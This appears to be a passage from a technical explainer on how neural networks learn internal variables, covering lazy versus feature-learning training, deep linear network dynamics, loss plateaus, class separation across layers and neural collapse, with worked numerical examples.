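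The network answered all four held-out facts correctly in one run and three of the four in a second run that started from different random weights. A network that had only memorised associations would have done badly, because the first person in each test had never appeared with the correct answer during training and had appeared with other answers. But the two runs gave only eight test answers, in an artificial world whose regularities Hinton knew in advance. He also shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. The experiment shows that backpropagation can find variables people have names for when the task is built around them, but a network trained on photographs may learn variables that people can't name.

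### Lazy training and feature learning

A network can also reduce its loss without finding new variables. In the lazy regime, the hidden weights barely move, and each input's representation stays close to what the random starting weights produced. Small changes across many hidden weights can still add up to a large change in the output, but the network behaves like a weighted sum of fixed features in which only the weighting is learned. In the feature-learning regime, the hidden weights move far enough to change what the units measure.

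Which of the two happens depends partly on the size of the starting weights. Suppose a network has an input of 1, a target output of 1 and two hidden units that contribute with opposite signs. Its output is a² − c², where a is the size of both the incoming and the outgoing weight of the first unit, and c is the corresponding size for the second. If a and c both start at 10, the output is 100 − 100 = 0. Moving them to 10.025 and 9.975 gives 100.5 − 99.5 = 1, so a 0.25% change in each weight is enough to reach the target. If both start at 0.1, the output is again 0, but a has to grow about tenfold to reach the target.

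When a unit has many inputs, its incoming weights form a direction in the space of the previous layer. Changing the weights by 0.25% leaves that direction as random as it was, while growing them tenfold replaces it almost entirely with the direction produced by the updates. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the same contrast for two-layer networks in general, with very large starting weights leading to the lazy regime and very small ones to the step-by-step learning of features.

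Fixed features can classify well if there are enough of them, as the K-means features of Coates and colleagues did, but somebody has to provide for every useful variable beforehand. Suppose the label depends on whether two particular pixels out of 1,000 differ, and nobody knows which two. Detecting a difference between two pixels takes two ReLU units, so a fixed set covering every pair would need 999,000 units, while a network that can move its hidden weights needs only two, provided it can find the pair. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) accordingly groups lazy training with methods whose representation a person has chosen in advance.

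AlexNet was not lazy in this sense, at least in its first layer, whose filters have a regular structure that random starting weights lack.

### Why broad distinctions come before fine ones

When hidden weights change during training, they do not all change at once. The clearest account of the order comes from deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. A deep linear network has hidden layers but no ReLU or other nonlinear function, so it can compute only what a single layer can and cannot solve exclusive-or. Its training is still nonlinear, because each layer's update depends on the weights of the other layers. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how the weights of such a network change over time.

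The same researchers later applied the solution to how children learn about categories. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, use four living things as an example. This version adds one property that all four share and one that the plants share:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
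| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network receives one input per living thing and must output that living thing's properties, which form one column of a table. Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method, splits this table into modes. Each mode has a strength s and pairs a distinction among the inputs with the corresponding pattern of properties.

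The animal–plant mode gives the canary and salmon a value of +½ each and the oak and rose −½ each. Weighting each item's entries in the table by these values and adding them up for each property gives 1 for "moves", −1 for "has roots", +½ for "flies" and "swims", −½ for "has bark" and "has petals", and 0 for "grows". The squares of these sums add up to 3, so the mode's strength is s = √3 = 1.73. The canary–salmon mode, with values of +0.71 and −0.71, involves only "flies" and "swims" and has a strength of 1. The oak–rose mode also has a strength of 1. The strongest mode, at √7 = 2.65, describes what the four items have in common. A broad distinction is stronger than a narrow one because more of the table depends on it.

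A signal travels along each mode through two layers. Write p for the strength of the incoming weights along the mode, q for that of the outgoing weights and a = pq for their product, which is how much of the mode the network has learned. Backpropagation gives

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ is a constant that sets the unit of time. The term s − pq is the remaining error. Each layer learns at a speed proportional to the other layer's weight, so when both are small, both learn slowly. If p and q are equal, the two equations combine into τ da/dt = 2a(s − a), whose solution is

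a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

with a₀ the value at the start. The curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. Setting a to s/2 shows that the mode is half learned at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1), so apart from the logarithm, the waiting time is inversely proportional to the strength.

The table compares a strong mode with a weak one for τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.01. The last column gives the corresponding curve for a network with no hidden layer that starts from zero.

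| Time | Two layers, s = 4 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, any s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12% | 3% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 4% | 53% |
| 1.00 | 88% | 7% | 63% |
| 1.50 | nearly 100% | 17% | 78% |
| 2.30 | nearly 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 4.00 | nearly 100% | 97% | 98% |

A two-layer network has half learned the strong mode at t = 0.75 and the weak one at t = 2.30. Without a hidden layer, every mode approaches its final value at the same rate. Training two layers together therefore makes the network learn the strong mode sooner, even though the second layer doesn't expand what the network can compute.

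For the four living things, the formula gives half-learning times of 1.05 for what they have in common, 1.49 for the distinction between animals and plants, and 2.30 for the distinctions within each pair (canary from salmon, and oak from rose). The hidden representations follow the same schedule, because an item's coordinate along a mode is its value in that mode multiplied by √a(t). All four items start at almost the same point, then the animals move away from the plants, and later each pair splits. If the network had learned the first two modes completely and the others not at all, it would score a canary 0.5 for both "flies" and "swims", treating it as an average animal. Saxe and colleagues liken such temporary mistakes to the false beliefs that children hold between periods of rapid learning.

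Saxe and colleagues also use the solution to show that a linear network with too few hidden units for all the modes learns the N strongest, where N is the number of hidden units, and drops the rest. Every other point where training could halt is a saddle, where the loss is flat but some direction still leads downhill, so there are no bad solutions to get trapped in.

### How far the linear solution carries over

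The formula depends on squared error, a small learning rate, small starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, but the pixels of a photograph are heavily correlated. An ordinary classifier also lacks the long list of properties. Its label for a canary photo is just "canary", which shares nothing with "salmon". If each input in the example had only its own class label, all four modes would have a strength of 1 and the network would learn them simultaneously. In an image classifier, any tendency to learn broad distinctions first has to come from similarities among the pictures, such as canaries looking more like other birds than like trucks, which the exact solution leaves out.

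Simulations give it some support even where its assumptions don't hold. Saxe and colleagues trained a nonlinear network on 32 uncorrelated inputs, each with 1,000 properties generated from a branching tree. The network's modes followed nearly the same curves as those of the linear network, though they cautioned that this match was probably specific to the problem. An older simulation of a nonlinear network that learned about living things also separated plants from animals first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual species.

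The exact solution also assumes that the starting weights already line up with the modes. In *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) dropped this assumption and started from random directions. They found that training has two stages when the starting weights are very small. First, the network's directions turn towards those of the data while the loss hardly changes. Much later, the strengths grow, from the largest to the smallest, and the loss falls. A network can therefore learn which directions to measure while its loss curve is flat. Their proof covers only linear networks with uncorrelated inputs in which one of the two layers starts at all zeros.

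### Plateaus and drops in nonlinear networks

When nonlinear networks start with small weights, their loss often falls in steps, with long plateaus between sudden drops. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because on each plateau the weights stay near a saddle point before the loss drops again. Kunin and colleagues proposed a procedure that predicts these steps for two-layer networks.

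The procedure divides the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones. A dormant unit hardly affects the output or, therefore, the other units. Its weights change direction much faster than they grow, and they turn towards the direction that gives the unit the highest utility. Utility is the unit's contribution to the output multiplied by the error that the active units leave, averaged over the training examples. The dormant unit that builds up utility fastest eventually grows large enough to become active. The loss then drops, all active units readjust, and the process repeats with the smaller error.

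Exclusive-or shows which weights give a unit high utility. The label is coded as +½ when the inputs differ and −½ when they match. A unit that pushes the output up has zero utility if both of its incoming weights are positive, because its gains on (1, 0) and (0, 1) exactly cancel its loss on (1, 1). This cancellation left the unlucky unit stuck. Among weight vectors of a fixed length, utility is highest in the directions (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the directions of the two units in the table above.

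Kunin and colleagues found that their predictions matched the order, timing and size of the drops in experiments with several kinds of network. One network, trained to add numbers on a clock face, learned wave-like features in order of how much each contributed to the target. Their analysis assumes squared error and very small starting weights. Their proof that the procedure agrees with actual training covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, and there is still no general proof.

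An even simpler description sometimes works. In *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026) replaced the units of a two-layer network with a handful of numbers and followed how those changed. For targets such as z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, where each term builds on the one before, the equations predicted a staircase with three steps, and real networks roughly followed it. The agreement surprised the researchers because they had not derived the equations through rigorous approximations. The predictions get worse on tasks where individual units specialise, as they commonly do in networks trained on images.

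A deep network takes longer to leave its first plateau when more of its layers start at a small scale ε. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated that this time grows like ln(1/ε) with two such layers and like 1/ε^(r−2) with r of them, where r is at least three. For ε = 0.01, these factors are 4.6 for two layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four. Layers that start at the normal scale affect only the constants.

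That result applies to networks with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and a single output trained with squared error. It also requires the label to have some direct correlation with the inputs. Exclusive-or fails this condition because neither of its inputs is correlated with the label. Rawal and DeWeese also found that, at the first escape, several features of the target start to grow together along one shared direction, in proportions fixed beforehand. This fits the linear theory, where a network with a single output has only one mode, but it means that deep networks do not always learn features one at a time.

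### How many examples a new variable needs

This account of when a variable emerges assumes that the training set contains enough evidence for it. With too few examples, chance patterns can hide the useful direction. Montanari and Wang studied how many examples a two-layer network needs. Each input is a list of d random numbers drawn from bell curves, and the label depends on only a few directions in the input space. Whether the network can find those directions from n examples depends on the ratio n/d.

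A network begins to learn some directions, the easy ones, within a fixed number of steps, however large the input dimension d is. Other directions are hard because the examples' average position along them does not depend on the label, even when the rest of the input is known. When swapping two quantities leaves the label unchanged, their sum is normally easy to learn and their difference is hard. Exclusive-or depends on whether its inputs differ, and this variable is hard in the same sense.

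Training can't find a hard direction until the curvature of the loss provides a downhill path, which happens only when n/d, the ratio of training examples to input dimensions, is above a threshold. In one test case, the label is the square of the input's component along a single hidden direction, so it doesn't reveal the component's sign. Montanari and Wang calculated a threshold of n/d ≈ 6.0 for a network with one hidden unit, and experiments with d between 1,000 and 4,000 agreed well. The best efficient method known for this problem needs only n/d = 0.5. With 1,000 input dimensions, plain training therefore needs about 6,000 examples to find the variable, while the best method needs about 500.

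Their theory may also explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does well on new ones only much later. In a run with d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell early while the loss on new examples stayed near its starting value. Then the unit turned towards the hidden direction, and the gap between the two losses closed.

Montanari and Wang trained only the first layer and kept the readout fixed. They proved how the curvature behaves after any fixed number of steps. Their simulations support, but do not prove, the hypothesis that the curvature also steers the later, decisive part of training. Photographs are also very different from random numbers drawn from bell curves, so we cannot convert the figure of 6.0 into a number of dog pictures.

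### Finding variables one layer at a time

To deal with more than two layers, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, replaced training with an explicit procedure that builds the network one layer at a time. For every pair of dimensions in the current representation, the program multiplies the two values, weights the product by the label and averages over the training set. These averages form a square table. The program keeps the directions in which the table is strongest, measures every example along them, and passes the results through random nonlinear units to form the next layer's representation.

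Exclusive-or is again a good check. Each input is coded as −1 or +1, and the label is +1 when the inputs differ and −1 when they match. Neither input correlates with the label, but the label multiplied by x₁x₂ is always −1, so the table has 0 on its diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its strongest directions are x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, with equal strength, and we can tell from the size of either one whether the inputs differ. Looking at products of pairs therefore finds a variable that looking at single inputs would miss.

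Training generally tends to find directions that are strongly related to the label and simple in terms of the current representation. The network can learn a direction once its relation to the label stands out from the noise of a finite sample, so different variables need different amounts of data. Each layer changes which relations are simple, so a later layer can pick up relations that were too complicated to detect in the pixels.

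This theory comes closer to real pictures than the others. Dandi and colleagues tested the recipe on CIFAR-10 photographs, with the ten classes merged into animals and vehicles. The recipe outperformed networks trained layer by layer with gradient descent when there were few pictures and few training steps, and it also beat random fixed features of the lazy kind. The mathematical link to training holds briefly at the start, with squared error, in a network whose layers learn one after another because each starts at a much smaller scale than the one before. The researchers hypothesize that the theory also describes ordinary deep networks.

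Ordinary image classifiers break most of these assumptions at once. They train all their layers together, usually with cross-entropy, on correlated pixels and often on a thousand classes. Rawal and DeWeese note in their review of earlier work that researchers have also seen stepwise loss curves in convolutional networks and vision transformers, but how visible the steps are depends on the scale of the starting weights and related settings. None of these theories can yet predict which variables a network such as ResNet-50 will find when trained on ImageNet, in what order, or how many photographs each one requires.

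## How successive layers pull the classes apart

Each layer gives every example new coordinates, so researchers can run a set of pictures through a trained network and measure at which layers the classes separate.

### What one layer does to all the points

A layer's weights and biases rotate, stretch, shear and shift the cloud of examples. Its nonlinear function then acts on each coordinate separately. Stretching enlarges the differences along a direction, while ReLU can erase them. If a unit's totals for two pictures are −1 and −5, the unit outputs 0 for both, and later layers can distinguish the pictures only through other units.

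The weighted sums alone cannot make the classes linearly separable. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that they leave linear separability unchanged as long as they map different inputs to different outputs. Every flat boundary before this step has a matching flat boundary after it, and vice versa.

Their measure of separability uses the boundary that keeps all examples of one class on the same side with the fewest examples of other classes. The score is 1 minus the ratio of these other examples to the number of examples in the class, so 1 means complete separation.

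In the earlier example, the inputs were −1 and 1 for pictures with an edge and 0 for a plain one. Any boundary that keeps both edge pictures on one side also keeps the plain picture there, so the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. The layer's weighted sums move the three points to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1). These still lie on a straight line with the plain picture in the middle, so the score stays at 0.5. ReLU then moves the two ends to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which bends the line at the plain picture and raises the score to 1.

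The weights determine where this bend falls, and badly chosen weights can cause ReLU to make classes less separable. For example, if a dog's total were −1 and a cat's were −5, ReLU would turn both into 0, and the difference between the two animals would be lost unless another unit preserved it.

### Two linked rings

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* calls the set of all responses to one object an object manifold. Two such sets can be tangled even if they never touch. The simplest case is a pair of linked rings. Ren and Lim (2026) use this case in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* to study which tangles a layer can undo.

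A classifier has to tell which of two rings a point belongs to. One ring lies flat around the origin, at the points (cos t, sin t, 0). The other stands upright, at (1 + cos s, 0, sin s), and passes through the centre of the flat ring. No plane can separate them. If the whole flat ring were on one side of a plane, the line segment joining its points (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) would be on that side too. That segment contains (0, 0, 0), which belongs to the upright ring.

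The linking number counts how many times one ring winds through the other, with a sign for the direction. It is 1 or −1 for these rings and 0 for two rings lying side by side. It is always a whole number, and it cannot change while the rings bend and stretch without touching. Two rings on opposite sides of a plane have a linking number of 0, because each could shrink to a point on its own side without meeting the other. A network must therefore unlink the rings before its readout can separate them.

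Ren and Lim prove that a plain ReLU network with three units in every layer cannot do this, however many layers it has. The rings must never touch along the way, because if a layer sends a point from each ring to the same place, all later layers treat the two points identically. The proof then checks each kind of step:

- **Reversible weighted sums.** These only rotate, stretch, shear, shift or mirror the space, so they can change the sign of the linking number but cannot make it 0.
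- **Weighted sums that flatten the space.** The shadows of two linked rings on a plane always cross. At a crossing, a point from each ring lands in the same place.
- **ReLU.** Imagine sliding each coordinate gradually from its old value to its new one. Positive values stay where they are and negative values rise to 0. The lower of two values never overtakes the higher one, and they can meet only at the very end. The rings therefore stay apart throughout the slide, and their linking number stays the same, unless ReLU itself merges two of their points.

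The same argument applies to any nonlinear function that never switches between rising and falling, but not to one that folds the line, such as the absolute value. For these rings, two folding layers of three units each are enough. The first layer replaces all three coordinates with their absolute values. The second subtracts 1 from the first coordinate and takes absolute values again. The readout then computes f = a₁ − a₂ + a₃ from the result.

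| Point | Ring | After the first fold | After the second fold | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | flat | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | flat | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | flat | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0) | upright | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (2, 0, 0) | upright | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | upright | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

On the flat ring, f equals 1 − |cos t| − |sin t|, which is never above 0. On the upright ring, it equals |cos s| + |sin s|, which is never below 1. A threshold of 0.5 therefore separates the two rings completely.

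ReLU units can produce the same fold if the layer is wider, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) requires two units per coordinate. A skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output, also allows the fold, because |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x). Residual networks, or ResNets, are built from blocks with skip connections.

Image classifiers work in far more than three dimensions, and Ren and Lim stress that adding dimensions removes almost any obstacle of this kind. They also estimated how strongly pairs of classes in CIFAR-10 are linked. The more strongly linked pairs tended to be harder for architectures that cannot fold, but this correlation does not show that the linking caused the errors.

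### Probing a network layer by layer

In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) fitted linear probes throughout ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50. He trained one set of probes to identify the class of a picture and another only to tell animals from objects. He used 90,000 ImageNet pictures from 300 classes, five sixths to fit the probes and the rest to test them. At each layer, he averaged every measurement over all positions in the picture.

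Accuracy rose almost linearly with depth on both tasks. It stopped improving around layer 124 for animals and objects, but reached its maximum for the 300 classes only after layer 151. In a vision transformer with a width of 1,024, accuracy levelled off around block 11 for animals and objects and around block 18 for the 300 classes.

The broad distinction thus becomes fully readable before the fine ones. A network could instead have recognised dogs, cats and horses first and then grouped them as animals. However, part of the gap may exist because choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among 300. Averaging over positions probably also lowers the scores of early layers, where much of the information lies in the arrangement of edges across the picture.

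The change looks much more sudden when measured by which pictures lie close together. For each picture, Doimo found the 30 nearest neighbours in a layer's latent space and calculated what share belonged to the same class. In ResNet152 this share was about 20% at layer 145, 50% at layer 148 and 70% at layer 151, and it ended at 83%. A flat boundary can divide a cloud of points that has no gaps, so a probe can succeed well before the classes form separate groups.

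Separability does not rise at every layer of every network. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) used probes to record which classes each hidden layer confuses. The classes became steadily more separable with depth in their convolutional network, but somewhat less separable in the early blocks of their vision transformer. In Doimo's transformer, separability rose almost linearly. Each study examined at most two transformers, so the difference could come from the network, the images or how the researchers fitted the probes.

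### The law of data separation

Probe accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so it says little about further separation once the probe makes no mistakes. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, used a measure without this ceiling, which they call separation fuzziness:

D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺)

The matrix S_w describes how far examples scatter around their own class mean, and S_b describes how far the class means scatter around the overall mean. The symbol ⁺ marks a form of inverse that works even though the class means differ in only some directions, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. With one dimension and two equally common classes, D is the variance within each class divided by the variance of the class means. If the means are at −2 and 2 and each class has a standard deviation of 2, then D = 4/4 = 1. Halving the standard deviation lowers D to 1/4.

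He and Su found that each layer of a trained network multiplies D by roughly the same factor ρ, so that after l layers

D_l ≈ ρ^l D₀

where D₀ is the value for the raw pixels. In a network of 20 layers trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, ρ was 0.818. At this rate D halves every 3.45 layers, and after 19 layers it is about 2% of its starting value. Across nine networks that differed in depth and training method, the correlation between the layer number and the logarithm of D was between −0.997 and −1.000.

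The law emerges during training. In an untrained network, D can even increase from layer to layer. The lower layers improve first, and the upper ones catch up later. In one run of 600 passes through the training pictures, the law began to appear around pass 100. It appears before the classes reach their final, highly regular arrangement.

More layers do not always help, because ρ can move closer to 1 as a network gets deeper. On Fashion-MNIST, 20-layer networks ended with a higher D than 8-layer networks. The final D was lowest at 6 layers for MNIST (handwritten digits), 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, which suggests that harder pictures need more layers. Width mattered too, since a network with only 20 units per layer separated the classes poorly.

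A network may be more robust if every layer reduces D by the same factor. Suppose two layers together reduce D to a quarter, and a disturbance raises each layer's factor by 0.01. If each layer multiplies D by 0.5, the disturbed result is 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.260. If one layer multiplies D by 0.25 and the other leaves it unchanged, the result is 0.26 × 1.01 = 0.263. He and Su prove that equal factors always minimise the effect of a small disturbance that is the same in every layer, but consider such a disturbance improbable in practice.

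He and Su report several limits to the law. It describes the training pictures, and it disappears without batch normalization, a step that rescales each unit's outputs to a standard mean and spread. In ResNets it holds from block to block but not from layer to layer. It does not seem to hold for the language model BERT, and some image networks with good test accuracy do not follow it either.

Layers can contribute unequally. *A spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) shows that the early layers learn features more effectively under some combinations of nonlinearity and noise, and the late layers under others. Equal steps therefore look more like a property of some trained networks than a general law of deep learning, and He and Su leave open what produces them.

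### Why depth helps when labels form a hierarchy

Depth is especially useful when simple distinctions combine into complicated ones. Suppose a label depends on three simpler labels, each of which depends on three simpler ones still, and so on for four levels down to black-and-white pixels. The top label depends on 81 pixels, which have 2⁸¹ possible combinations, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. A network that works level by level needs only 40 small rules (27 + 9 + 3 + 1), each with eight cases.

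Such a solution is useful only if training can find it. Daniely (2026) proves in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* that it can under certain conditions. The labels must form levels, such as "curved line" at a low level and "leaf" at a higher one. Each label on the lowest level must be a simple function of the input, and every other label must be a simple function of labels on lower levels. A function is simple in this sense if it is the sign of a polynomial of limited degree. Exclusive-or qualifies because it equals the sign of −x₁x₂ for inputs of −1 or +1.

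Under these conditions, a residual network trained one layer at a time learns all the labels without information about which level each belongs to. The numbers of examples and units it needs grow only as fixed-degree polynomials in the number of labels and the input size.

In Daniely's procedure, each layer computes random nonlinear features of the current predictions, and training adjusts only the weights that combine those features. The first layer learns the lowest-level labels. Its predictions have the right sign but may be too weak to use for learning the next level, so further layers push them toward −1 or +1 while skip connections carry them forward. Once the predictions are close to those values, the labels on the next level become simple functions of them, and the process repeats.

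The guarantee requires a very deep network. With a million training examples, Daniely's formula gives more than 510 layers per level of the hierarchy, even with the most favourable values. This depth is sufficient for the proof, but real networks may need far fewer layers.

A more serious gap is that every training example must come with all of its correct labels, including the low-level ones. Daniely acknowledges that a picture of a dog is usually labeled "dog" but not also "animal". An ImageNet classifier receives no labels for curves, fur or muzzles and has to learn useful intermediate variables without them. A hierarchy does not guarantee that it can, because if the steps between input and label amounted to a cryptographic function, learning from the final label alone would probably be intractable.

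Daniely also considers a teacher whose additional labels are majority votes over randomly chosen steps in a hidden calculation. With enough of these labels, the task has a suitable hierarchy with high probability. A network could therefore benefit from many rough labels, even if none of them matches a single intermediate step.

### Information that a network holds but may not use

The theorem describes layers that use earlier predictions, but probe results cannot confirm that ResNet152 works this way. A probe at layer 124 can distinguish animals from objects, but the later layers might identify a terrier without using that distinction.

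In the toy network with three latent dimensions, a probe can find information that has no effect on the decision. The network gives photo A, represented as (2.0, 0.5, 1.0), and photo C, represented as (4.0, 2.0, 1.0), the same probability of showing a dog. Suppose A and similar photos were taken indoors, and C and similar photos outdoors. A probe that computes 2.0h₁ + 1.5h₂ gets 4.75 for A and 11.0 for C, so it could easily separate the two settings.

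Training can also fit a probe's own weights to chance patterns. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Wei and colleagues therefore note that anyone interpreting a probe must take its capacity into account. Doimo's results are fairly safe from this problem because he fitted the probes to 75,000 pictures and tested them on 15,000 others. A linear probe's failure is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form that no flat boundary can capture.

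To find out whether a network uses a variable, researchers have to change the representation along that variable's direction and see whether the network's output changes. In the toy network, adding (2.0, 1.5, 0) to photo A's representation would change the probe's prediction from "indoors" to "outdoors" and leave the probability of "dog" at 0.73.

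## Why examples end up in clusters, and what the clusters encode

In trained classifiers, the examples of a class usually gather around a common point, although classes can be linearly separable without forming clusters. This is partly because the cross-entropy loss favours tight, evenly spaced classes when the size of the weights is limited. Another reason is that similar pictures tend to land close together, even when training on their labels does not push them together.

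### How the loss draws a class together

Write w_k for the readout weights of class k, and ignore the biases. The score of class k is w_k·h, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This score is high when h is long and points in the same direction as w_k. For an example whose true class is y, the cross-entropy loss equals

L = ln(1 + Σ e^(−(w_y − w_k)·h))

where the sum runs over all the wrong classes k. The loss falls as h aligns with the weights of its own class and turns away from the others. It falls fastest when h moves in the direction

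Σ p_k (w_y − w_k)

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to wrong class k. The wrong classes with the highest probabilities therefore have the most influence on where the example moves.

In the toy network, this direction is a multiple of (1.5, −2.0, −0.5) for every dog and the opposite for every cat. This pushes dogs and cats apart but does not bring the dogs together. Photos A and C have the same probabilities, so they receive the same push. If their representations could move freely, they would stay 2.5 units apart as they moved.

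Clustering also requires a limit on the length of the representations and readout weights. Once every example is on the correct side, lengthening either one widens all the gaps between scores, so the loss alone would let them grow forever. Designers usually prevent this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Training then favors short representations that still produce wide gaps, and differences between two dogs add length without widening any gap. Moving photos A and C to their midpoint, (3.0, 1.25, 1.0), leaves both losses at 0.31 but lowers their average squared length from 13.1 to 11.6. Training could then move dogs further from cats without exceeding the original average.

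The same is true for any class. With the readout fixed, moving all of a class's representations to their mean never raises their average loss, because the loss curves upwards as a function of h. The move also lowers their average squared length by exactly the variance within the class.

### The four properties of neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) measured what happens when training continues after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training pictures. The loss can still fall in this terminal phase because the probabilities of the true classes can move closer to 1. The researchers found four tendencies, which they collectively named neural collapse. Two of them concern centred class means, which are the class means minus the overall mean.

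1. The representations of each class shrink towards their class mean.
2. The centred class means become equally long, and every pair of them forms the same angle, the widest possible for that number of classes. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.
3. The readout weights of each class line up with its centred mean.
4. The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

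The angle follows because the K centred means add up to zero. If each is scaled to length 1 and c is the cosine of the angle between any two, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. This must be 0, so c = −1/(K − 1).

| Classes | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 4 | −0.333 | 109.5° |
| 10 | −0.111 | 96.4° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.06° |

Three centred means form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron; in general, K means need K − 1 dimensions. The angles between centred means can exceed 90° even when the last layer ends with ReLU, whose outputs are never negative, because centring can make coordinates negative. For example, the means (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are perpendicular, but subtracting their average of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) leaves three vectors at 120° to one another.

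Papyan and colleagues trained three families of convolutional networks on seven standard datasets, including ImageNet. The families were VGG, a plain stack of layers; ResNet, which has skip connections; and DenseNet, in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. They trained all the networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes the plain training update using a small random batch of pictures at a time. Collapse progressed throughout the terminal phase across these datasets and architectures. The researchers argue that collapse makes networks more robust and more accurate on new pictures, but in their results the test accuracy of ResNet and DenseNet on ImageNet fell during this phase.

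### Why this arrangement gives the lowest loss

No one has proved that neural collapse occurs in ordinary deep networks trained on photographs. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021) therefore simplifies the problem. Its model discards every layer before the last and treats the representation of each training example as a list of numbers that the optimisation can set freely. The optimisation minimises the average loss while keeping the average squared lengths of the readout weights and of the representations within separate fixed limits. Fang and colleagues proved that if all classes have the same number of examples, every best solution shows neural collapse.

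For the cross-entropy loss, two inequalities are enough to see why. Let m be the average gap between the score of the true class and the score of a wrong class, over all examples and all wrong classes. Because the loss curves upwards as a function of the gaps, unequal gaps cost more than equal ones, so

average loss ≥ ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−m))

with equality only when every gap is m. The best solution therefore has equal gaps that are as wide as possible. Write w̄ for the average of the readout weights over the classes, and μ_k for the mean representation of class k. Adding up the gaps gives

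m = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (w_k − w̄)·μ_k ≤ (K/(K − 1)) √(E_W E_H)

where the second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths.

The average gap reaches this ceiling only if every representation equals its class mean, since any spread would use up length. The weights w_k must also average to zero, and each μ_k must be the same positive multiple of its w_k. If all the gaps are also equal, w_k·w_k − w_j·w_k has the same value for every pair of classes j and k. The weights, and therefore the means, then have equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, and the class with the highest score is always the one with the nearest mean.

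With three classes and both limits at 4, the widest possible gap is 1.5 × 4 = 6, which gives a loss of 0.005. Perpendicular classes with the same lengths would have a gap of 4 and a loss of 0.036. With 1,000 classes, the widest possible gap is only 0.1% larger than the perpendicular one, so the exact angle hardly matters.

A best solution is useful only if training reaches it. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* that, in a closely related model with weight decay, every other point where training could halt is a saddle, as in the deep linear networks described earlier. They also trained a ResNet-18 with its readout fixed in the symmetrical arrangement from the start and its latent space cut to one dimension per class. This reduced the memory needed for training by more than 20% without making the network less accurate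 on new pictures.

Fang and colleagues used their model to predict that when the ratio of examples per class between large and small classes exceeds a certain value, the readout weights of all the small classes merge into a single vector, so the network can no longer tell these classes apart. They then trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 with seven classes of 5,000 pictures and three smaller ones, and the weights merged at almost exactly the predicted ratio.

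The free-variable model leaves out the input pictures. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved a version of collapse that includes them. Their network has one hidden layer, small starting weights and no weight decay. The data must be unusually easy, with any two inputs correlating positively if they share a class and negatively otherwise. Each class then collapses onto a single direction, though its examples can still differ in length. The uncentred class means become perpendicular to one another, as in the ReLU example above.

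### How complete the collapse is

The proofs describe training examples at the end of very long training. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the original researchers said they also saw collapse on test pictures, but at a much slower rate. Later teams disagree. One concluded that collapse happens only on the training set, while another found that it carries over to test pictures and even to new classes.

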